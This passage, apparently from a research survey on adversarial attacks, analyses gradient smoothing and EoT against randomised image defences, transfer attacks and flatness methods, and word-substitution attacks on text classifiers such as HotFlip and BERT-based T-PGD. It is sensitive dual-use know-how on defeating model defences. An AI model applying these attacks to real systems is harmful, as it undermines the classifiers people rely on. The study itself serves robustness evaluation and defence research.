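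Pintor and colleagues lowered k-WTA's accuracy from 67% to 9% on 100 test images with 2,000 copies per step, but they also ran more steps and fixed a simpler fault. Many versions of PGD return the last image they reach, even if an earlier one already fooled the model. This is a serious problem on a jagged loss surface, and it happened for 23% of the images in the original style of attack on k-WTA. Keeping the best image takes almost no extra computation. In SecML-Torch's demonstration on five images, that change alone lowered accuracy from 100% to 60%, and averaging over 300 nearby points lowered it to 20%. Five images are only an illustration, but WT-PGD as published also returns its last image, so it may be discarding some successful attacks too.

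### Why smooth defences should give the attacker little

On a smooth surface, the gradient at a noisy copy is approximately

$$\nabla L(x+\eta) \approx \nabla L(x) + H\eta,$$

where H is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. The noise averages to zero, so Hη does too, and only ∇L(x) is left. If the loss looks like a plane or a simple bowl over the range of the noise, the smoothed gradient is the same as the ordinary one. The attacker computes 16 gradients to learn what one would have shown, and picks up a little sampling error as well.

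Pintor and colleagues offer a test for roughness that takes little compute. It draws 100 points very close to an image and flags the image if their losses differ from its own by 10% or more on average. The test flagged all ten images they tried on a k-WTA model, and none on an adversarially trained model that kept 48% accuracy under PGD. Eustratiadis and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces of nine leading defences from RobustBench, a public ranking, as examples of smooth surfaces. They didn't run WT-PGD on those defences, so the prediction that it would gain little there is well motivated but untested.

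An attack can fail even on a smooth loss surface. Pintor and colleagues attacked six published robust models with no limit on how much the image could change, which should make success certain, but the attacks still failed on some images for every model. They attribute the failures to poor local optima, such as flat regions. Smoothing with noise much narrower than a flat region wouldn't help, because every noisy copy of the image would land in the same region.

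### How researchers test these defences now

EoT has become routine for randomised defences, but it is rarely enough alone. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a defence that combines predictions from several noisy versions of an image at different resolutions. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. The researchers then attacked a copy of the model that used a simpler rule for combining the predictions. The resulting images reduced the real model's accuracy to 32.6%. Adding EoT reduced it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%.

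The simpler rule therefore had about four times the effect of the first use of EoT, though how much each change seems to contribute depends on the order of the changes. This fits the plots of the loss, in which averaging over the model's randomness removed the large spikes but left small ones. The researchers saw no consistent improvement beyond 100 draws.

Many evaluations use far fewer draws than that. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that going from 5 to 20 draws cut its own defence's accuracy by about 19 points at a limit of 8/255. Of those points, 6.34 came between 10 and 20 draws, so the attack was still improving when the test stopped. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses 5 draws in its PGD tests and reports 76.10% accuracy after 100 steps. It also includes other checks, such as Square Attack, which uses only queries. Accuracy was higher under Square Attack (81.81%) than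 under the gradient-based AutoAttack (76.63%), as one would expect if the gradients are informative. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that 5 draws are enough.

More draws can require a great deal of computation against purification defences, which clean up an image with a generative model before classifying it. *TARO* (2026) used 20 draws in one test, which limited it to 64 images, with results averaged over three trials. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces how robustness estimates for DiffPure, a well-known purification defence, fell over time. The original evaluation gave 70.64% on CIFAR-10. PGD with EoT and full gradients gave 46.84%, and an attack with the model's randomness held fixed gave 16.8%.

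It is debatable whether the last figure is the right one. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced this kind of test to separate real purification from the effect of randomness. Liu and Wei regard the extra accuracy under random draws as gradient masking that EoT can't remove. But a real attacker usually knows only the distribution of the draws. If different draws require different changes to the image, there may be no single image that fools the classifier on most draws. Some of the extra accuracy would then be real protection against that attacker.

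Other evaluations plot the loss surface directly. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for defences that compress and reconstruct an image, to test whether realistic reconstructions only seem robust because they hide gradients. The plots showed no extra spikes, and PGD with true gradients was the best attack or close to it, so hidden gradients don't seem to explain the robustness. But at a perturbation limit of 16/255, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better, which suggests some gradient masking at that distance.

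Averaging also cannot remove a consistent bias, however many samples the attacker takes. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that shifts the scores it returns to query attackers in a consistent direction. Earlier defences mostly added random noise. If the true slope is +1 and the scores imply −1 plus noise, averaging removes the noise and leaves the attacker with an estimate of −1.

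## Does smoothing help an attack carry over to other models?

When an attacker can compute the gradients of an undefended image classifier, smoothing helps little, because plain gradient steps already fool it. Fooling other models with the same altered images is much harder. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard network, ResNet-50, with ten plain gradient steps per image. The altered images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but they fooled twelve other models only 21.7% of the time on average. Averaging gradients over nearby inputs narrows this gap considerably, though researchers disagree about why.

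### A shared trend under private ripples

Wu and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2018. Two accurate classifiers must have roughly the same boundaries between classes, so their losses should rise in similar directions over longer distances. But each loss also has small local variations of its own, which affect the gradient at any single point. The substitute model's variations don't help the attacker predict the target's loss. Averaging the gradient over nearby points should remove them and leave a direction that raises the target's loss as well.

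To test this, they measured the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each of 5,000 images, they averaged the substitute's gradient over m noisy copies and left the target's gradient unsmoothed. They tested one pair of networks from the same family and one pair from different families. The similarity rose steadily with m for both pairs.

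The similarity remained low, at roughly 0.2 or less, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an unshared part with a squared length of 19, at right angles to the shared part and to all other unshared parts. The plain gradients then have a similarity of 1/20, or 0.05. If the unshared parts are independent from copy to copy, averaging the substitute's gradient over 20 copies raises the similarity to 0.16. Averaging over infinitely many copies raises it only to 0.22, because the attacker can smooth the substitute but not the target. Even 0.16 is high for an image of 150,528 numbers, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.003.

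Wu and colleagues also split a gradient of one network, ResNet-34, into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small change to the image along either one altered ResNet-34's answer. A small change along the averaged direction also altered the answer of a different network, DenseNet-121, but even a large change along the remainder did not.

### The variance-reduced attack

Wu and colleagues called the attack based on this idea the variance-reduced attack. It uses 20 noisy copies per step, and WT-PGD later used the same kind of step against defences.

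For the main ImageNet test, with the smoothing width and the pixel limit both at 15 out of 255, they gave both attacks 100 gradients per image. The plain attack took 100 steps of size 1 and the smoothed one took 5 steps of size 5. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Substitute | Target | Plain | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | 27.6 | 60.7 |
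| VGG-13 | ResNet-152 | 14.3 | 33.5 |
| VGG-13 | VGG-19 | 90.6 | 96.4 |

Smoothing helped in all 20 pairs of models tested. It helped least between the two VGG networks, where the plain attack already succeeded more than 90% of the time.

One might worry that the small steps handicapped the plain attack, but another experiment in the paper makes this unlikely. With 5 steps of size 5, plain examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time. Using 100 small steps raised this to 62.2%, while spending the same 100 gradients on averaging raised it to 82.2%. (The image samples may differ slightly between the experiments.)

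The ripples explain only part of transfer. In the five-step test, examples made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time, far less than in the other direction. Wu and colleagues point out that similarity between two models is the same both ways, so it can't explain the difference. Smoothing raised the success rate from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 to 49.2%, still 33 points below the other direction.

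In the later conference version, *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu and Zhu (2020) found that the benefit of extra copies levels off after about 30. The smoothed examples also survived rotation, blurring and JPEG compression better than plain ones, although the attack had averaged only over Gaussian noise.

### Where smoothing barely helped

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues used LeNet, a small and fairly inaccurate network, as a substitute for ResNet-20. Smoothing raised the success rate from 30.8% to 31.7%, even though the smoothed attack used 100 gradients and the plain attack only 5. With a single large step, smoothing lowered the rate from 29.0% to 28.7%.

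Their explanation is that LeNet had not learned the data well. It classified 76.9% of test images correctly, compared with 92.4% for ResNet-20, so its boundaries probably lie in different places. LeNet's loss may instead have few ripples to remove, but the results in the opposite direction favour the first explanation. ResNet-20's loss clearly has ripples, since smoothing raised the success rate of attacks built on it from 85.9% to 97.6% against a DenseNet. Against LeNet, the same smoothing raised the success rate only from 24.9% to 26.9%.

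So the failure fits the hypothesis, and it also shows that averaging can only uncover a trend that two models already share. Later theory also links transfer to both smoothness and similarity. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) reports that Yang and colleagues derived a lower bound on transfer in 2021 from the smoothness of the models and the similarity of their gradients.

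### Variance tuning

In 2021, Wang and He, in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, added averaging to an attack with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. They define the "gradient variance" at an image as the average gradient nearby minus the gradient at the image itself. (This is a difference between two gradients, not a variance in the statistical sense.) At each step, the attack adds the value from the previous step to the current gradient:

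$$\nabla L(x^t) + \Big(\text{average of } \nabla L \text{ near } x^{t-1}\Big) - \nabla L(x^{t-1}).$$

If the gradient has hardly changed since the previous step, the first and last terms nearly cancel, leaving the averaged gradient from one step earlier. On a rough loss surface they don't cancel, so some of the variation that averaging removed returns. Wang and colleagues write the method with all three terms evaluated at the current image. In that form the first and last terms cancel exactly, and variance tuning is the same as smoothing with momentum.

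The noise is also close to what Wu and colleagues used. It is uniform between −24 and 24, which gives it a standard deviation of 13.9. With 20 noisy copies per step, the success rate of attacks transferred from one Inception network to another rose from 43.6% to 71.7%. Against an adversarially trained target, it rose from 13.1% to 32.8%. Both attacks took ten steps, so the one with noisy copies computed about 20 times as many gradients. These figures don't show how much of the gain would remain if both attacks computed the same number.

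### Averaging over transformed images

Instead of adding random noise to each copy, an attacker can resize, shift or darken the image or convert it to greyscale, then average the gradients of the results. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) tested 46 such transformations along with ones from earlier attacks, and used a genetic search to find a good combination. The best combination it found used 33 transformations and 165 altered images per step. It fooled normally trained ImageNet models 92.6% of the time on average, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier attack tested.

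The variety of the samples seems to have mattered more than their number. With a random 30 of the 165 images, the attack had roughly the same success rate and ran about seven times as fast, whereas giving the earlier attacks more samples barely improved them.

Distorting the image too much makes the attack less successful. When Yun and colleagues applied the transformations from a smaller combination one after another to the same image, the average success rate was 26.1%, compared with 88.9% when they applied them separately. The substitute model correctly classified only 21.0% of the heavily distorted images, so its gradients on them probably had little to do with the original image, much as with overly wide Gaussian noise.

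Yun and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why averaging helps. Let K again be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance, and let G_σ be the gradient averaged over Gaussian noise of width σ. The rate at which G_σ changes in a direction u is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L(x+\eta)\,(u\cdot\eta)\big].$$

The gradient is never longer than K, and the average size of u·η is σ√(2/π). It follows that

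$$\|G_\sigma(x)-G_\sigma(y)\| \le \frac{K}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\|x-y\|.$$

The paper's bound has σ² where it should have σ, because the last integral in the proof loses a factor of σ. The printed bound is false for noise widths above 1, and the one-dimensional loss K|x| is a counterexample near zero. The corrected bound shrinks as the noise widens, like the standard bound of K√n/σ, but it doesn't grow with n, the number of input values.

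However, the theorem covers only noise added to the image, and most of the transformations don't work that way. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the idea by experiment. They measured how similar the gradients were from one attack step to the next, and found that attacks with steadier gradients tended to transfer better. But the steadiest gradients came from Gaussian noise with 165 images per step, which transferred slightly worse than a combination of transformations with only 30, so steadiness can't be the whole explanation. Resizing and recolouring may reproduce some differences between models that random noise doesn't.

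### Searching for flat regions

Other attacks look for an adversarial example whose neighbours also have a high loss. If the target's loss is a slightly shifted version of the substitute's, an example on a broad plateau will still work, while one on a narrow peak will miss the target's peak. The idea comes from training, where some researchers think models in flat regions of the training loss perform better on new data.

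Ordinary smoothing already favours broad peaks. For a small width σ and a smooth loss,

$$L_\sigma(x) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}(x).$$

At a peak the second derivatives are negative, and the sharper the peak, the more their sum lowers the smoothed loss. Maximising the smoothed loss therefore favours flatter peaks, even if they are somewhat lower.

The newer methods aim for flat regions more directly. RAP finds the nearby point where the loss is lowest and tries to raise the loss there. GNP penalises the length of the gradient at the adversarial example. The slope of that penalty involves second derivatives, which would take a lot of computation to calculate in full, so the attack estimates the part it needs from the difference between two nearby gradients. PGN uses a similar estimate to reach flat regions, and MEF samples the neighbourhood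 to approximate its worst points. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines averaging with the worst-case approach. Its attack draws random noise, pushes each draw in the direction that most weakens the attack, and then averages over the draws.

### Comparing the attacks under common settings

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) tested more than 30 methods under the same conditions, and Wang and colleagues have now covered over 100. Wang's group made the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16, and gave these attacks ten steps. Unlike the published averages, the averages below leave out ResNet-50 itself. ViT is a vision transformer, a very different design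 from ResNet-50.

| Attack | Main addition to plain steps | Success on 12 other models (%) | Success on ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 21.7 | 7.5 |
| Momentum | Earlier gradients | 33.1 | 14.5 |
| GNP | Penalty on the slope at the example | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Variance tuning | Average over uniform noise | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| RAP | Worst nearby point | 49.8 | 23.8 |
| GRA | Average over neighbours, with damping | 65.4 | 46.3 |
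| PGN | Flatness, from gradient differences | 68.2 | 50.1 |
| MEF | Flatness, from sampled neighbours | 75.7 | 68.4 |
| OPS | Average over noise and transformations | 90.4 | 90.6 |

OPS, the best attack in the table, developed directly from smoothing. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) gives pseudo-code for an attack built on OPS. For every random displacement of the image, the attack applies several transformations, computes a gradient for each, and averages all the gradients. OPS has surpassed the success rates from 2018 and 2021. However, some newer attacks do worse than variance tuning, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that earlier papers chose weak baselines.

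The ranking still favors methods that average over many copies, because the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, which gives those methods more computation. The success rate also counts every wrong answer, including any that the target model would have given for the original image. That probably explains why even plain steps have a 39.7% success rate against the adversarially trained model.

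All the examples come from one undefended substitute, so they may understate the risk to defended targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that letting attackers also choose a defended substitute multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet.

In another respect, the usual tests may be too generous to the attacker. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) notes that much of the literature assumes some prior knowledge of the target, although a pure transfer attack should have none. Yun and colleagues also tested Google's commercial image classifier, a more realistic target whose training data they didn't know. There, their best combination lost most of its lead over the best earlier attack, succeeding 82.1% of the time compared with 81.3%.

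### Does flatness cause transfer?

Flatness and transfer often improve together. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) added one technique to five existing attacks, and all five then produced examples that lay in flatter regions and fooled more models. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports the same pattern for its own attack, with plots of the loss around four randomly chosen images. But these techniques change the direction of the whole search, so they could improve transfer and flatness separately. The papers that introduced PGN and MEF acknowledge that the link lacks a theoretical explanation.

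In 2024, Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, challenged the idea that flatness is enough. Let δ be the change to the image, x' the altered image, and D(x') the target's loss on it minus the substitute's. Under several assumptions, they derive the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\,D(x')^2 \le M + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\,\|\nabla L(x')\|^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\Big|\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}(x')\Big|\Big],$$

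where M measures how much the two models differ on the original images and C is at most 1. They call the gradient term flatness. Since the curvature term can be large where the gradient is small, they conclude that a flat example need not transfer well.

This is a good objection to methods like GNP, which use only the slope at one point. It is weaker against flatness in the usual sense, where the loss changes little across a neighbourhood, because that also requires low curvature. The bound also applies only to small changes. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 gives δ a squared length of about 590, so the bound is probably far too loose to predict real losses. A quantity in an upper bound can also have little effect on the thing it bounds.

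Fan and colleagues then built an attack that penalises the average gradient length around the example, which in effect searches for a flat neighbourhood. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, it fooled a vision transformer 93.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the best competing attack. Their experiments therefore support flatness in the broader sense, even though they argue against the narrower sense on theoretical grounds. The absolute figures need some caution because RAP scored 62.6% on a vision transformer in their tests and 23.8% in the 2026 benchmark.

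The benchmark also suggests that flatness methods succeed partly because they sample nearby points. GRA averages gradients from nearby points without an explicit flatness penalty and comes within three points of PGN, while GNP penalises the slope at a single point and gains less than six points over momentum. A cleaner test would give every attack the same noisy copies and number of gradients, and vary only the penalty.

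Flatness on the substitute model does not by itself determine how well an example transfers. A flat region is useless if the loss there is low, and *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) stresses that the attacker must also keep the loss high. Transfer also depends on the target model. In tests reported in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, RAP beat PGN on MobileNet, by 89.1% to 85.9%, but lost to it on a vision transformer, by 23.7% to 50.7%. Because the ranking reversed, no single score measured on the substitute could rank the two attacks correctly for both targets.

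## Why can small random noise not be added to words?

The smallest possible substitution in a text replaces one whole word with another. An attacker can add small random noise to a word's embedding instead, but converting the result back into text either restores the original word or produces a different one.

### The word-substitution problem

A word-substitution attack starts from a text of n words. Each position has a candidate set, the list of replacements permitted there, and the attacker looks for the combination of replacements that raises the loss most. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example "I like to eat lunch in this cafe". "Like" may become "fancy", "love" or "adore", and "cafe" may become "restaurant", "cafeteria" or "eatery". Four replacements give "I love to have brunch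 in this eatery".

If each word in an n-word text has k substitutes, the attacker can keep the word or choose one of the k, so there are (k+1)ⁿ possible texts. With five substitutes per word, the seven-word sentence "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" has 6⁷ = 279,936 versions, and a computer could test them all. A 20-word sentence has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ versions, which would take 116 years to test at a million per second.

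Attackers usually also limit the number of changed words. With at most m changes, the count is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{n}{j}k^{j}.$$

The 20-word sentence with at most four changes has about 3.2 million permitted versions. Limiting the number of changes helps much less with long texts. Lei and colleagues allowed up to 15 substitutes per word and changes to 20% of the words, which gives a 215-word film review about 10⁹⁶ permitted versions.

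The candidate sets are supposed to preserve meaning and grammar. Lei and colleagues keep a substitute only if its similarity score passes a threshold and a language model gives the new text a probability within a factor of about 7.4 of the original's. They dropped the second test for spam emails, which contain too many corrupted words. But they test each substitute on its own, so two that fit separately may clash when used together. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) takes candidates from a masked language model, which predicts the words that fit a context. This helps with grammar more than with meaning, since "good" and "bad" often fit the same gap.

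### Noise on embeddings

Smoothing works on images because the model accepts inputs with a little noise added, the noise preserves the trend in the loss, and small steps lead to valid inputs. Embeddings clearly meet only the first condition.

Language models can process embeddings that have been moved to points between words. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) added random noise to the embeddings while training models to follow instructions. A judge model rated one model's answers better than an older system's 29.8% of the time when it was trained without the noise, and 64.7% of the time when it was trained with it. The model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. So the loss at these in-between points was at least informative enough to learn from.

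The trend is harder to estimate. The loss may well change gradually near a word's embedding, but the attacker needs to know the loss at other words, which can be far away. Lei and colleagues point out that even synonyms may not have close embeddings. Small noise therefore samples the loss only around the current word. Noise large enough to reach another word may also cross regions where the loss behaves quite differently.

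Embeddings fail the last condition because adding noise to a word's embedding, like taking a gradient step, almost never produces exactly the embedding of another word. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes the same problem in a training method that alters embeddings. Training still works because the network only has to compute a loss from the altered embeddings, but an attacker has to submit text.

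### Rounding to the nearest word

The obvious repair is to replace the noisy embedding with the nearest word. Let w be the original word's embedding, x another word's and η the noise. The noisy point is closer to x than to w when

$$\eta\cdot\frac{x-w}{\|x-w\|} > \tfrac{1}{2}\|x-w\|.$$

*dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule while studying a privacy method that disguises words with noise. The left side is the distance the noise moves towards x. Movement in any other direction does not affect the choice between these two words.

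Suppose the nearest other word is at distance 1. The noise must then move more than 0.5 towards it. For Gaussian noise, the movement along any one direction has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the embedding has:

| Width σ | Chance that the noise passes 0.5 | Average changes in a 20-word text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 in 10 million | 0.000006 |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 0.96 |
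| 0.5 | 16% | 3.2 |

A smaller width makes every change to a pixel smaller, but it only makes changes to rounded words rarer, and each one is still a full substitution. If an attacker used σ = 0.1 and rounded a batch of 16 noisy copies of a 20-word text, only about one batch in 11,000 would contain a changed word. In the other batches, all 16 copies would be the original text, and the attacker would learn nothing by averaging their losses.

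The table counts one neighbour per word, but a real vocabulary has thousands. This hardly matters at σ = 0.1, because even if 20,000 other words all lay at distance 1, the chance of a change would be at most 0.6%. It matters a lot with wider noise, because the many distant words together create far more chances for a change than the few close ones.

Asghar and colleagues measured the distances in several published embedding tables. In a 300-dimensional, 400,000-word version of the widely used GloVe table, noise has to move a word's vector 2.9 on average towards its nearest neighbour before that neighbour becomes a closer match than the original word. The replacement is then often a poor one, because moving the vector only 1.0 in the direction from the nearest neighbour to the 101st makes the 101st a closer match than the nearest. At σ = 2.9, the nearest neighbour is a closer match than the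 original 16% of the time, and the 101st would be a closer match than the nearest more than a third of the time.

Their experiments support this. They applied noise of many strengths to 5,000 random words, and the method almost always returned either the original word or one outside its 100 nearest neighbours. (Their noise is not Gaussian, but in hundreds of dimensions it behaves much like Gaussian noise.) In a sample medical note, "clinic" stayed the same while "depression" became "evanston" and "weekly" became "quiz". The method sometimes returned close substitutes, such as "poplar" for "oak". To get more of them, the researchers added a step that ranks a word's neighbours and draws from the ranking, regardless of the actual distances.

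### Attacks that move embeddings and recover words

An attack can move embeddings along the gradient instead of at random, then convert them back to words at the end. Gong and colleagues (2018) recovered the words by nearest-neighbour search. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) compared its own attack with two versions of this method, on three classifiers and two sets of film reviews. One version takes a single gradient-sign step, and the other uses DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route across the boundary between two labels.

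| Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random word changes | 0.8–2.7% | 10% |
| Gradient-sign step, then nearest word | 25.0–41.1% | 4.3–10.6% |
| DeepFool, then nearest word | 23.9–35.2% | 2.7–11.3% |
| TextBugger | 80.2–95.2% | 4.2–10.2% |

The gradient clearly helps, since both versions do far better than random changes. But TextBugger does even better by trying actual edits and keeping the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. Part of its advantage comes from misspellings such as "fo0lish", which the other attacks cannot produce, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rounding.

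*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) argues that Gong and colleagues' method replaces every word with a neighbour and produces word salad. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, the method changed at most about a tenth of the words, probably because most of the displaced embeddings rounded back to the original words. A larger step would change more words and might well make the text incoherent.

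Another option is to move only towards real words. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) does this, then finds the word that moved furthest and replaces it with the word it moved towards. In one example, replacing "this" with "that" changed a classifier's answer from negative to positive. The paper reports that earlier methods without this restriction almost never produced such texts, though its own evidence consists of a few examples.

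The most successful of these attacks is T-PGD, described in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It applies PGD to the embeddings, passes them through several layers of BERT, a masked language model, and converts the result into text with the output layer that BERT uses to fill in missing words. Unlike nearest-neighbour search, this layer takes the context into account.

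One small step usually leaves the recovered text unchanged, so T-PGD continues from the displaced embedding, not from the recovered word, and the steps add up until some word changes. T-PGD computes the gradients on the attacker's own BERT model and uses only the predicted labels from the target model. On short film-review sentences, it fooled four target models between 93.6% and 97.3% of the time.

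Yuan and colleagues also replaced the gradient steps with random noise of the same mean and variance. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 97.0% to 47.5%, and the altered texts were less similar to the originals. The direction of the steps therefore matters a lot. Some of the successes with noise may have little to do with the embeddings, because each attempt begins by masking a random word and letting BERT fill the gap.

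An attack counts as successful here if it changes the model's answer. Three human judges matched the correct label 92% of the time on 100 original sentences, 68% on 100 T-PGD sentences, and 48% on sentences from BERT-Attack, which only queries the target model. Guessing would give 50%. Many of the successful attacks had probably changed the sentiment for human readers too, or at least made it unclear.

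### Why embedding distance is a poor measure of meaning

Embeddings are trained on the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close. Li and colleagues found that in word2vec, another popular embedding table, "better" would count as the nearest neighbour of "worst". They switched to the five nearest neighbours in GloVe and called these "guaranteed to be semantically similar". That claim is too strong, since GloVe is also trained on which words occur together.

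Yuan and colleagues remove antonyms with WordNet, a database of relations between words. This prevents swapping "good" for "bad" but doesn't prevent every reversal of meaning. For example, no list of antonyms is likely to pair "now" with "not", so the filter would probably miss a change from "I would now recommend it" to "I would not recommend it". A limit on the total embedding distance doesn't reliably exclude this edit either, because the distance depends on how the two words are used in general, not on their effect on this sentence.

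Asghar and colleagues note that embedding distance is an effective way to find words related to a given word. But an attack picks the neighbour that changes the prediction most, and against a sentiment classifier that will often be a word with the opposite sentiment. Opposites can therefore make up a large share of the words the attack picks, even if they are a small minority of the neighbours. Hou and colleagues report that attacks which only query the model also tend to change the meaning, so better gradients alone would not solve the problem.

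### How hard is the search in the worst case?

Lei and colleagues prove that the word-substitution problem is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no method can always find the best text in polynomial time.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. The corresponding text has three words with embeddings 3, 5 and 8, and each word has one substitute with embedding 0. The classifier's output is minus the squared difference between the sum of the embeddings and 11. It reaches its maximum of zero when the attacker replaces the 5 and keeps the rest. A method that always found the text with the highest output would therefore solve every subset-sum problem.

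The paper says that the problem is hard even for convex classifiers. Its printed formula omits the minus sign, and with the minus sign the function is concave, but the claim is still true. It follows from another NP-hard problem, which is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point gets a word whose embedding has one entry per link, with +1 if the point is at one end of the link, −1 if it is at the other and 0 if it is at neither. Each word has one substitute, whose embedding has all the signs reversed, and choosing the word or its substitute puts the point in one group or the other. The squared length of the summed embeddings is convex and equals four times the number of links between the groups, so maximizing it solves the network problem.

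These classifiers are artificial, and a real attacker needs only a text that fools the model, not the best such text. The result rules out a fast method that always works, but it is weak evidence of how hard an ordinary sentiment classifier is to attack.

Lei and colleagues also looked for networks on which a simple search must do well. Let f(S) be the highest output the attacker can reach by changing only the positions in S. The function is submodular if returns diminish, so that adding a position to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. Greedy search adds one position at a time, always the one with the largest gain. If f is submodular, the gains from the best m positions, each taken alone, add up to at least the remaining gap to the optimum. The largest gain must then close at least 1/m of that gap. After m steps, the share of the gap still open is at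 most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{m} \le \frac{1}{e},$$

so greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible gain.

They state this property for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network in which each filter scores separate groups of words for a pattern and passes on its highest score. The output is a weighted sum of these scores, with no negative weights, and no substitute word may lower any filter's score.

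The theorem also requires that each word have only one substitute. Suppose three filters, P, Q and R, all start at zero and have weight 1. The first word has two substitutes, one that scores 1 on both P and Q and another that scores 1 on R. The second word's only substitute scores 1 on P, and the third word's scores 1 on Q. Changing the first word alone gives an output of 2, and allowing the third word to change as well adds nothing. But if the first two words may already change, allowing the third to change raises the best output from 2 to 3, so returns have increased. With several substitutes per word, a classical result on greedy choice still guarantees that a search that picks the best single replacement each time achieves at least half the best possible gain.

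The other network is a recurrent one that reads one word at a time and carries a single number forward. Its weights on that number must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave. This excludes the common ReLU function, and tanh is concave only for positive inputs. The recurrent network in Lei and colleagues' experiments carried 512 numbers forward, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

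Many classifiers will not have diminishing returns. If a spam filter reacts only when two particular words appear together, adding either word alone has no effect, so greedy search has no basis for adding the first one.

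## How well does a gradient predict the effect of changing one word?

Greedy search picks the single replacement that raises the loss most. An attacker can find it by running the model on every candidate, but a seven-word sentence and a 20,000-word vocabulary give about 140,000 candidates. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al.) instead uses a single gradient to make a first-order estimate of each candidate's effect on the loss. These estimates are good when the new word's embedding is close to the old one's, but can have the wrong sign when it is far away.

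### One gradient for every substitute

Let e be the current word's embedding, e' the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e. In these symbols, the estimate is

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx g\cdot(e' - e).$$

*CamoDocs* (2026), which studies attacks on systems that look up documents for a language model, derives a shortcut. At any one position, g·e is the same for every replacement, so g·e' is enough to rank them. Multiplying the embedding table by g gives all 20,000 scores at once. (To compare replacements at different positions, the attacker has to subtract g·e again.)

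When changing several words, HotFlip computes a new gradient after each change and adds up the estimates. Using only the gradient at the original text would take less computation, but would miss how the changes interact. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to two embeddings, the missing term is approximately δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, where H₁₂ holds the second derivatives that link the two positions. If a spam filter reacts only when two particular words appear together, that interaction is the whole effect. Ebrahimi and colleagues used only the original gradient to generate examples for adversarial training, because speed mattered more there. They used the stronger search for testing.

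HotFlip was designed mainly for changing single characters, and it fooled an undefended news classifier 98% of the time. When it changed whole words, it produced adversarial examples for only 41 (2%) of the film-review sentences that the target classifier had got right. This low figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of the gradient estimate, because the attack's restrictions may have left few replacements to choose from. A replacement had to have a similar embedding to the original word and the same part of speech, and the attack could not change common function words.

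### How the error grows with distance

Write δ for e' − e. The exact change in a smooth loss is

$$L(e+\delta) - L(e) = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + R,$$

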